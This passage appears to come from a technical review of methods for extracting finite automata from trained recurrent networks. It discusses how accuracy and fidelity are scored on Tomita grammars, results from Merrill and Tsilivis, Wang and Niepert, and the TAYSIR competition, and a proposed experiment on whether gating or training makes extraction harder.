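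This explains why the automata extracted from Elman networks on grammar 2 had an average accuracy close to 100% although only about 10% of them were correct. Automata that rejected every string would have produced the same high average. It also weakens the finding that, for most networks, accuracy fell as a grammar's entropy rose. Entropy measures how evenly a grammar divides strings into accepted and rejected ones, so an automaton that gives every string the same answer also tends to score lower as entropy rises.

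Small changes to the test set can shift this baseline considerably. Grammar 5 contains no strings of odd length, so adding the strings of length 13 would raise the score for rejecting everything from 66.6% to 83.3%. In the 2017 study, automata for grammar 5 stayed at 67% until the network had learned the language. Those automata were tested on strings of 200 symbols, half of them in the language, so a constant answer would have scored 50% and the 66.6% baseline does not apply.

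Hou and Zhou's "000" task has a similar problem. If the lengths from 5 to 20 and the symbols were uniformly random, 57% of the strings contained 000 and should be rejected, so an automaton that rejected everything would score 57%. An automaton at the 70% threshold had gained only 13 of the 43 points between that baseline and a perfect score. On "0110", rejecting everything scores 15 out of 16, but that would not have met the task's 100% threshold.

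Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on accepted strings and the accuracy on rejected strings, so an automaton that accepts every string or rejects every string scores 50%. It works less well when a language has very few strings. There are only seven accepted strings for grammar 2, so a mistake on one of them lowers the score by about 7 percentage points.

### Averaging over the number of clusters

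Wang and colleagues' success rate counts every $K$ from 3 to 15 equally, including values too small to succeed. Grammar 5 needs four states, so $K=3$ must fail and the maximum success rate is 12/13, or 92%. In the 2017 study, the minimum string length raised the number of states to six for grammar 3 and seven for grammar 7, which lowered their maximum rates to 77% and 69%. The 50% success rate for grammar 3, the lowest in that study, was therefore about two thirds of its maximum.

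The average also mixes two questions: whether any $K$ gives a correct automaton, and how small that $K$ can be. Suppose three networks have learned grammar 5 perfectly but need different numbers of clusters, and that every unsuccessful run gives an automaton that rejects everything:

| Score | Correct from $K=4$ | Correct from $K=15$ | Correct from $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 97.4% | 69.2% | 66.6% |
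| Success rate | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the best automaton | 100% | 100% | 66.6% |

The networks that need 15 and 16 clusters have almost equally low success rates. If one keeps only the best automaton, the network that needs 15 looks as good as the one that needs 4. The three networks classify every string in the same way, so all the differences come from the number of clusters.

The 130 automata are also not independent, because thirteen come from each network and share its hidden states. The sample is really ten networks, which is still enough to show a complete separation. If every second-order network gave at least one correct automaton and no GRU did, a permutation test on the ten networks of each type would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

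Choosing the best of several automata is risky because some will score well by luck. Hou and Zhou stopped at the first $K$ that reached 70% accuracy. With 500 test strings, an automaton whose true accuracy is 67% has about an 8% chance of reaching 70%, and they tried up to 199 values of $K$. Dave and colleagues avoided this problem in their clustering experiments by choosing the automaton on a separate validation set.

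### Long strings and large automata

Longer test strings can favour an extracted automaton over its network. In 2017, Wang and colleagues trained second-order networks with only nine neurons on grammars 3 and 4. The networks were perfect on short strings, while the automata extracted from them were 93% and 98% accurate. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes as the length increased, and the automata made fewer.

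The automata scored higher on longer strings because the mix of strings in the test sets changed. As Wang and colleagues pointed out, test sets of longer strings contain a larger share of rejected strings, and these automata rejected most of the same strings as the correct ones. For grammar 4, the share of strings in the language falls from 21% at length 20 to 0.03% at length 100. Among 100,000 random strings of length 200, the expected number in the language is 0.006, so an automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly score 100%.

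Fidelity also means little without the number of states. An automaton with one state for each binary string of up to 12 symbols, 8,191 in all, can match any network perfectly on those strings. But it would be a lookup table, and its outputs on longer strings could be arbitrary. A paper should therefore report an automaton's size along with its fidelity on strings longer than those used to build it.

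### Scoring states instead of strings

Some researchers compare a network's hidden states directly with the states of the target's minimal DFA, as the ambiguity score does for clusters. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 random regular languages, then trained classifiers to identify the current DFA state from the hidden state. The classifiers became less accurate as the DFA grew, and nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones.

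Michalenko and colleagues explained this by showing that the networks often merged a few DFA states into one. In one example, a network merged two states of a six-state automaton because both represented a similar pattern of digits. Merging states this way gives a machine that accepts every string in the language and possibly some others.

They also measured whether the decoder preserved transitions, meaning that decoding a hidden state and then following the DFA gives the same result as running the network one step and then decoding. A decoder can identify individual states well and still get some of the transitions between them wrong.

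Extraction can succeed even when a network scores low on such tests. The faulty parity network could use one hidden state for all strings with three or more 1s. That state would stand for both Even and Odd, so a decoder would often be wrong, yet the four-state automaton copies the network exactly. State scores measure how closely a network follows the target automaton, which is a stricter requirement than behaving like some small automaton.

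### Exact checks and what sampling can guarantee

When the target language is known, the accuracy of an extracted automaton can be checked without test strings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes that the equivalence of two DFAs can be checked in polynomial time. A simple method runs both automata in parallel from their start states and lists every pair of states they can reach together. If one state in a pair accepts and the other rejects, the automata differ. For automata with 15 and 4 states, there are at most 60 pairs, so the check is almost instant.

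Comparing an automaton with a network is much harder. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera studied networks that assign a weight to each string. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether an Elman network with ReLU activation and exact arithmetic is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton.

The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve in general. An Elman network of this kind can simulate any program by storing the program's memory as the digits of a neuron's value. Marzouk and de la Higuera built a network that gives a string of $n$ a's the probability $1/2^{n+1}$ for as long as the simulated program keeps running. A one-state automaton gives every such string this probability, so the two are equivalent only if the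 program never stops. An algorithm that could check their equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem.

Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem solvable, but solving it can still take exponential time. Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered the largest difference between the probabilities that a network and an automaton assign to any string. Deciding whether this difference exceeds a given value is NP-hard for strings of limited length, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

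The NP-hardness result also applies to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision, because the network in the proof does not use its memory. All the difficulty comes from the probabilistic automaton, so the result gives no reason to expect gated networks to be harder to check than Elman networks.

Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether an algorithm can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings whose weight reaches a threshold, a question closer to the task in extraction. For ReLU networks, an earlier result they cite, by Chen and colleagues, seems to answer it. That result proves that no algorithm can always decide whether any string's weight exceeds a given threshold, and deciding that is essentially the same as deciding whether the network matches a DFA that rejects every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera did not settle the question for sigmoid and tanh.

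A network on a real computer has finitely many states, so an exact check is possible in principle. But 100 neurons with 32 bits each allow up to $2^{3200}$ states, far too many to list. Researchers therefore usually rely on sampling. If an automaton and a network agree on all of $m$ independent random strings, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about

$$\frac{3}{m}$$

of strings from the same distribution. For 1,000 strings the limit is 0.3%, and for 100,000 it is 0.003%. The guarantee does not extend to other lengths or to kinds of string that the sampler rarely produces, such as deeply nested brackets.

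### Whether the observer chooses the machine

A more basic objection is that the extracted automaton may reflect the method of measurement rather than the network. Kolen made this argument in *Fool's Gold* with two examples.

Kolen studied a tanh network with three neurons and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of its first neuron. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other. After seven steps, some of the points gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. However finely one divides the state space of such a network, some regions will contain states that later produce different outputs, so the extracted machine will look nondeterministic.

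The other example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes l or r for the left or right half. Each rotation gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and their lengths differ by at most one. The sequences from all possible speeds form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, a more complex class. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the complexity depends on how the observer divides the space.

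This conclusion applies less strongly to a trained network. The context-free language in the example comes from many points moving at different speeds, while a network is a single system. Training also fixes which final states count as accepting, so the way the hidden states are divided affects only the approximation to the network's language, not the language itself. A network as unstable as Kolen's first example could not satisfy the conditions of Casey's theorem, because small disturbances would soon change its outputs.

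Wang and colleagues (2017) answered Kolen by starting their second-order networks from different random hidden states. With $K$ below 8, the automata for most grammars were inaccurate and varied a lot. With larger $K$, accuracy rose and the variation almost disappeared, so neither the initial state nor the exact number of clusters mattered much.

This shows that extraction can be stable, but it doesn't test Kolen's claim directly, because Wang and colleagues compared separately trained networks and didn't measure whether nearby states within one network move apart. Repeated success suggests that such divergence wasn't a serious problem in these networks. But the evidence covers only second-order networks, and the 2018 failures of Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs show that one can't assume the same stability for them.

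Query extraction avoids much of the objection. Kolen defines two states as the same only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs. L* uses the same principle, so a misplaced boundary can't add false states to its automaton.

### How the TAYSIR competition scored extraction

In spring 2023, an online competition let researchers test their extraction methods on a shared set of trained networks. It had two tracks, one for networks that accept or reject strings and one for networks that predict the next symbol (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). More than 40 teams registered, and seven submitted over 700 models in total.

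According to TAYSIR's *Call for Participation*, the organisers judged each model by how well it approximated the original network and how simple it was. The first criterion is a form of fidelity, so correcting a network's mistakes did not improve a model's score. Some of the networks were inaccurate. An LSTM trained to recognise enzymes from their protein sequences was only 59.8% accurate, and a perfect copy of it would have the same accuracy.

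The organisers measured simplicity by memory use and computing time. They accepted any kind of model and ran each one as a closed program, so they could not count its states. These measures let them compare automata with other models, but the results also depended on how efficiently a team had written its code. The winning entry, *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023), did not use the networks' internal states.

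TAYSIR was a competition between extraction methods, and its results can't show which networks are easiest to extract from. Eyraud and colleagues chose the networks from more than 10,000 and left out those on which their k-means baseline already did as well as possible. If that baseline worked more often on one architecture, leaving those networks out would have removed evidence that the architecture is easier to extract from.

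The accept-or-reject track had five GRUs, three Elman networks, two LSTMs and a transformer. Three pairs of recurrent networks shared the same data, but the networks within each pair were not well matched. In one pair, the Elman network had 32 neurons and the GRU had 512. In another, a GRU and an LSTM had 64 neurons each, but the GRU was 73.0% accurate and the LSTM 59.8%.

### A protocol for comparing architectures

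A comparison designed to show whether gates make extraction harder could follow these rules:

1. Score learning separately. Test every network on strings several times longer than those in training, and report how many networks of each type fail. Then compare extraction among the networks that passed.
2. Where the target language is known, compare each extracted automaton with the minimal DFA exactly instead of using test strings.
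3. Measure fidelity on equal numbers of strings at each length. Where possible, use as many strings that the network accepts as strings that it rejects, and include near misses, such as accepted strings with one symbol changed. Report what a constant answer would score on the same strings.
4. Let $K$ rise to at least eight times the number of states in the minimal DFA. Choose it by fidelity on separate validation strings, and report the smallest $K$ that works as well as the size of the minimised automaton.
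5. Apply both k-means and L* to the same networks. For LSTMs, run k-means on the hidden state alone and again with the cell state included.
6. Count each network once, however many automata it gives, and train enough of them. If extraction worked for all ten second-order networks but only six of ten GRUs, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). With 20 networks of each type and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.003.

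## Whether training changes the result when the gates stay the same

Two networks with the same equations can store a language in very different ways, so even a well-designed comparison of architectures leaves open how much training matters. If changing how a GRU is trained makes it easy or hard to extract from, its gates can't be the whole cause. There is good evidence that extraction from Elman networks trained differently can succeed where it failed in 2018. There is much less evidence for gated networks, and almost none for them on grammars 5 and 6.

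### Training past perfect accuracy

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, compared automata from the same network at different points in its training. Their method, state merging, needs no fixed number of clusters:

1. Run the network on a sample of strings and build a prefix tree, with one node for each prefix. Each node stores the network's hidden state after that prefix and whether the network accepts there.
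2. Merge two nodes if the network accepts at both or rejects at both, and if the cosine of the angle between their hidden states is above a threshold, usually 0.99. The merged node keeps the transitions of both.
3. Minimise the resulting automaton.

The two-neuron Elman network for parity, for example, has three codes, which are A = (−1, −1), B = (1, −1) and C = (1, 1) when −1 replaces 0, as in a tanh network. The string 1101 gives a chain of five nodes with the codes A, B, C, A and B. Merging nodes with the same code leaves three states and turns the chain into a loop. Adding the strings 0, 10 and 111 supplies the missing transitions, and minimisation then merges A and C, as before.

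Merrill and Tsilivis trained tanh Elman networks with 100 neurons on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, giving the correct answer for every prefix. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on strings of 200 symbols. With 300 short strings in the prefix tree, state merging always found the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6, and found it for grammar 7 in three of five runs.

Merrill and Tsilivis also ran k-means with 20 clusters as a baseline. It gave the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6, but for grammar 7 it gave a one-state automaton with 57% accuracy. In 2018, k-means had given almost the opposite results on the same kind of network, an Elman network. It worked on grammar 7 but found no correct automaton for grammars 5 and 6. The 2018 limit of 15 clusters may explain part of that failure, but Merrill and Tsilivis found that the exact number of clusters made little difference. The training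 was also very different. One pass through Merrill and Tsilivis's data contained 10 million labelled prefixes, while the 2018 networks learned grammar 5 from about 3,000 short strings.

Training kept simplifying the networks' states after their answers on the test strings had stopped changing. The networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes, but Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more. For grammar 6, the network had 100% accuracy after both 2 and 20 passes, but after 20 it needed far fewer strings in the prefix tree to give a correct automaton. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging, but before minimisation, also tended to fall as training continued, apart from some sudden spikes.

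Merrill and Tsilivis suggest saturation as the cause, but call this explanation speculative. Their networks' weights kept growing during the extra training, and larger weights push the outputs of tanh neurons towards −1 and 1. Two fully saturated vectors of 100 neurons that differ in one sign have a cosine of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 merges only identical ones. Real vectors are not fully saturated, but their bound shows that the threshold still merges only vectors with the same saturated version if each vector is within 0.029 of that version after both are scaled to length 1.

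If growing weights are the cause, longer training could help GRUs as well. In the earlier example of a GRU for grammar 5, irrelevant neurons with update gates at 0.95 drifted from 0 to 0.56 over 16 symbols. Doubling the weights and biases of such a gate raises it to 0.997, and the neuron then reaches only 0.04. The neuron settles even more slowly, but it hardly moves during a short string, so the clusters become tighter. An LSTM's cells could still count after saturation, and Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting an automaton with counters from it instead. They tested neither GRUs nor LSTMs.

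### How states merge during learning

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched states merge while a network learned parity. They trained an Elman network with 100 ReLU neurons on all strings of up to 10 symbols. After each pass through the data, they treated every string's hidden state as a state of an automaton and counted two states as the same if they were very close together.

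The automaton began with a few states, because the small starting weights placed all hidden states close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network had in effect memorised the data. As the training error approached zero, states began to merge. Once enough of them had merged for the automaton to become finite, the network's error fell suddenly on strings of every length, including 10,000 symbols. The final automaton had many more than two states, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

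Nothing in the training rewarded a small number of states. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the way gradient descent treats two strings that need the same answer after every continuation. A one-dimensional version of their model shows the idea. Let $x$ be the distance between the two hidden states and $d$ the sensitivity of the output to that distance, so that the outputs differ by $dx$. Gradient descent on $\tfrac12(dx)^2$ changes both:

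$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -d^2x, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = -x^2d.$$

The difference $x^2-d^2$ then stays constant. If $x$ starts at 0.1 and $d$ at 1, $x$ shrinks to zero while $d$ stays near 0.995, and the states merge. If $x$ starts at 1 and $d$ at 0.1, $d$ shrinks to zero instead, so the states stay apart and the network learns to ignore the difference between them. Both networks give the same answers, but an extraction method has to handle more states in the second.

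In the full model, two states that agree on all future answers merge if

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

$N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $G$ is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between hidden states, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Merging therefore needs enough data, small starting weights and long enough strings. The experimental results were consistent with these conditions. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same correct answers after every continuation, and states for very short strings did not merge. With too little data or large starting weights, the network fitted its training strings perfectly but did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols.

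Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with tanh neurons and on random automata with up to seven states. They describe the theory as independent of architecture, but they did not test a GRU or an LSTM.

Their condition suggests that gates could matter. In an Elman network, small enough starting weights make $G$ arbitrarily small. A GRU with weights near zero and no biases has an update gate of ½ and a candidate near 0, so each step halves the distance between hidden states, however small the weights are. $G$ therefore can't start far below ½. If the data contain all strings up to some length, each extra symbol in $m$ also halves the number of continuations, and with $G = ½$ the two effects cancel. Longer strings then have no advantage in merging. This is only a prediction from a simple formula, and training may soon move the gates away from ½. But it describes how gates could slow the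 merging and so make extraction harder, even though a GRU can represent parity with two clean states.

### Noise and penalties that favour discrete states

Researchers can also deliberately push a network towards discrete states. Oliva and Lago-Fernández added random noise to each neuron's input while training their Elman networks, which stayed accurate for a million symbols. For a neuron whose previous value is near 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. A disturbance of −1 changes the neuron's output from 0.46 to −0.46 if the input is 0.5, but by less than 0.001 if the input is 5. Training therefore favours large inputs, which saturate the neuron.

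They also penalised the size of the weights, which silences neurons not needed for the task. The noise on each neuron is proportional to its previous value, so a silent neuron receives no noise and can stay at zero. For grammar 3, only 4 of the 20 neurons remained active, each with a value near −1 or 1. The network's eight clusters reduced to the five-state minimal DFA. Oliva and Lago-Fernández recovered the minimal DFA for all seven Tomita grammars, including 5 and 6, and for two other regular languages.

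*Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) combines the same noise with an extra layer that receives both the input and the recurrent state. The extra layer can compute the current answer, so the recurrent neurons need to keep only what matters for later symbols. The hidden state should therefore contain fewer distinctions, but the recurrent layer again uses tanh without gates.

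In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained an ungated tanh network with as few as two neurons to add binary numbers one digit at a time, which requires it to remember whether to carry a 1. With an added penalty in the training loss, the error suddenly dropped to zero, even when the training set contained only 16 additions. Anselmi proved that solutions of this kind keep the hidden states in separate regions, and that each step maps these regions into the interior of one another. Small errors therefore can't build up, and the network adds numbers of any length correctly.

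These methods may not work the same way in a GRU. Noise on the input to a gate would push the gate towards 0 or 1, but a gate at 1 copies the old state along with any error in it. Noise added to the stored state would penalise this copying and favour a network that keeps rewriting its state. Anyone testing these methods on a gated network would therefore have to specify where the noise enters.

### Forcing a GRU to choose among learned states

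The most direct evidence on gated networks comes from Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*. (This is Cheng Wang, not the first author of the 2018 comparison.) They added a step to the ordinary GRU or LSTM that pulls the hidden state towards one of $k$ learned vectors, called centroids. If $u_t$ is the hidden state that the ordinary network computes and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the centroids, the new hidden state is

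$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t\cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t\cdot s_j/\tau)}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and lowering the temperature $\tau$ shifts more of the weight to the centroid that best matches $u_t$. With two centroids whose products with $u_t$ are 5 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.993 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.99995 at $\tau = 0.5$. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the network selects a single centroid at each step. Wang and Niepert proved that a network without a cell state, such as a GRU, then behaves exactly like a DFA.

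Extraction doesn't need k-means, because the centroids already serve as the states. The state after each symbol is the centroid with the largest weight, and the majority rule gives the transitions as before.

Wang and Niepert used GRUs with 100 neurons, 50 centroids and $\tau = 1$. They obtained the minimal correct DFA for grammars 1 to 4 and 7, and each network used only as many centroids as the DFA has states. Ordinary networks usually need several times as many clusters. So a GRU with its gates intact can learn one compact code per DFA state if training keeps its hidden state near a few points.

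But this doesn't explain the 2018 failures. Wang and Niepert trained a constrained GRU on a grammar only if an ordinary GRU had first reached 100% training accuracy within an hour, which excluded grammars 5 and 6. Clustering had already worked for ordinary GRUs on the other five grammars in 2018.

The same constraint has a different effect on an LSTM, because it limits the hidden state but not the cell state. Wang and Niepert trained LSTMs with ten neurons on balanced brackets mixed with letters. The ordinary LSTM tracked the nesting depth mainly in its hidden state, whose values drifted. The constrained LSTM, whose gates could also read the cell state directly through peephole connections, used two main hidden states, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and recorded the depth in one cell. Clustering its hidden states would give two distinct clusters but would not recover the depth.

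The constrained LSTM also handled deeper nesting much better. After training on brackets nested at most 5 deep, the networks had these error rates on strings of up to 100 symbols nested 10 to 20 deep:

| Network | Larger training set | Smaller training set |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary LSTM | 33.4% | 47.2% |
| constrained LSTM | 25.5% | 34.7% |
| constrained LSTM with peepholes | 0.1% | 18.9% |

The constraint made the network more accurate but moved its memory where extraction from the hidden state would miss it. An LSTM that learns a language better is not necessarily easier to replace with a small automaton.

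Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) also applied the constraint to Elman networks in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*. One task was to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels read one at a time. After the same number of passes through the data, the constrained Elman network and the constrained GRU failed to converge, while the constrained LSTM with peepholes reached an error rate of 0.8%. They did not extract automata from these networks, so the results show how well each type learned under the constraint, not how easy it was to extract automata from it.

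They also tried stricter versions that select one centroid instead of averaging, which raised the LSTM's error rate from 0.8% to 4.1% or 6.7%, depending on the method. The exact proportions in an average of centroids can carry extra information, so a network at $\tau = 1$ may not be a true finite automaton, although those trained on the Tomita grammars behaved like one.

### Transducers from real data

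Ginn and colleagues changed the training of their Elman networks to get more accurate transducers. Their method first matches the symbols of each input with parts of its output. For "run" and "runs", it matches the letter n with "ns". The network then learns to predict each piece of output from its current hidden state and the next input symbol, so every hidden state receives direct training. They combined this training with their penalty on the spectral norm.

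After training, the procedure runs the network on the training words and on thousands of artificial ones, to observe as many transitions as possible. After clustering, it splits ambiguous clusters, beginning with the start state and including those where one symbol produced two different outputs. Splitting a cluster can make transitions into it ambiguous, so the procedure then returns to the clusters that lead to it. It also drops rare transitions and minimises the resulting automaton.

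In a test of word inflection, the transducers were more accurate than those from two standard learning algorithms for 21 of 22 languages. They did much worse at converting spelling to pronunciation, with accuracies between 6% and 60%. The network reads from left to right, so when it reaches the c in "cat" or "cent", it hasn't read the vowel that determines whether the c sounds like k or s.

Ginn and colleagues also compared their training task with two others on four datasets: telling correct word pairs from incorrect ones, and predicting the next pair of symbols. None of the three was consistently better, so changing the training task doesn't always change how well extraction works. They didn't test any gated networks, so we can't tell from their results whether avoiding gates helped.

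### Few changes tested both with and without gates

| Change in training | Networks | When the network must answer | Grammars 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| longer training (Merrill and Tsilivis) | Elman | after every symbol | correct automata |
| noise and a weight penalty (Oliva and Lago-Fernández) | Elman | after every symbol | correct automata |
| learned centroids (Wang and Niepert) | GRU | at the end of the string | not tested |
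| four wrong labels (Wang and colleagues) | Elman, second-order, MI-RNN, GRU, LSTM | at the end of the string | not reported |

Only the last of these studies made the same change to gated and ungated networks and then extracted automata from both. The change was to introduce wrong labels, and extraction suffered most for the ungated MI-RNN. This tests how well extraction copes with bad data, not whether better training makes a network easier to extract from.

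Both successes on grammars 5 and 6 used Elman networks that had to answer after every symbol. That requirement may matter as much as longer training or noise, because it forces a network to keep accepting and rejecting states apart at every step, whereas a network that answers only at the end can store its state in almost any form until then. The 2018 networks had to answer only at the end, and their training also differed in length and data. Ginn and colleagues' comparison of training tasks suggests that the effect of the task may be small, but their data contained nothing like grammars 5 and 6.

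The Elman results show that the equations of Elman networks did not make their failure in 2018 inevitable. The same may be true of GRUs and LSTMs, whose failure looked identical, but nobody has shown this by clustering gated networks trained in these ways on the two hard grammars.

### An experiment to separate gates from training

Researchers could train Elman networks, second-order networks, GRUs and LSTMs on grammars 5 and 6. Half of each type would answer only at the end of the string and half after every symbol. Training 20 networks for each combination of type, grammar and way of answering would require 320 networks, far fewer than the 1,416 that Muškardin and colleagues trained on regular languages. The researchers would save each network when it first becomes perfect on long strings, train it for ten times as many steps, save it again, and run the same extraction methods on both versions.

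If gates are the cause, GRUs should need more clusters than Elman networks under every kind of training. If training is the cause, both types should improve by similar amounts and differ little when trained the same way. If gates only delay the merging of states, GRUs would do worse at the first save but catch up by the second.

Elman networks and GRUs differ in more than one way, so a further test should use only GRUs and vary only the starting bias of the update gate. A bias of −5 starts the gate near 0.007, which makes the GRU behave almost like an Elman network if its reset gate is open. A bias of 0 starts it at 0.5, and a bias of 3 at about 0.95. All three versions have the same equations and can learn the same solutions. If the version with a bias of 3 needs many more clusters than the others after reaching the same accuracy, then starting training with gates that keep most of the previous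 state makes extraction harder.

The saturation explanation can also be tested without further training. One can multiply all the weights and biases of a trained GRU by 2 or 4, check that it still classifies long strings correctly, and cluster its hidden states again. If k-means then finds the correct automaton where it failed before, extraction had failed because the weights were too small, not because of the gates.
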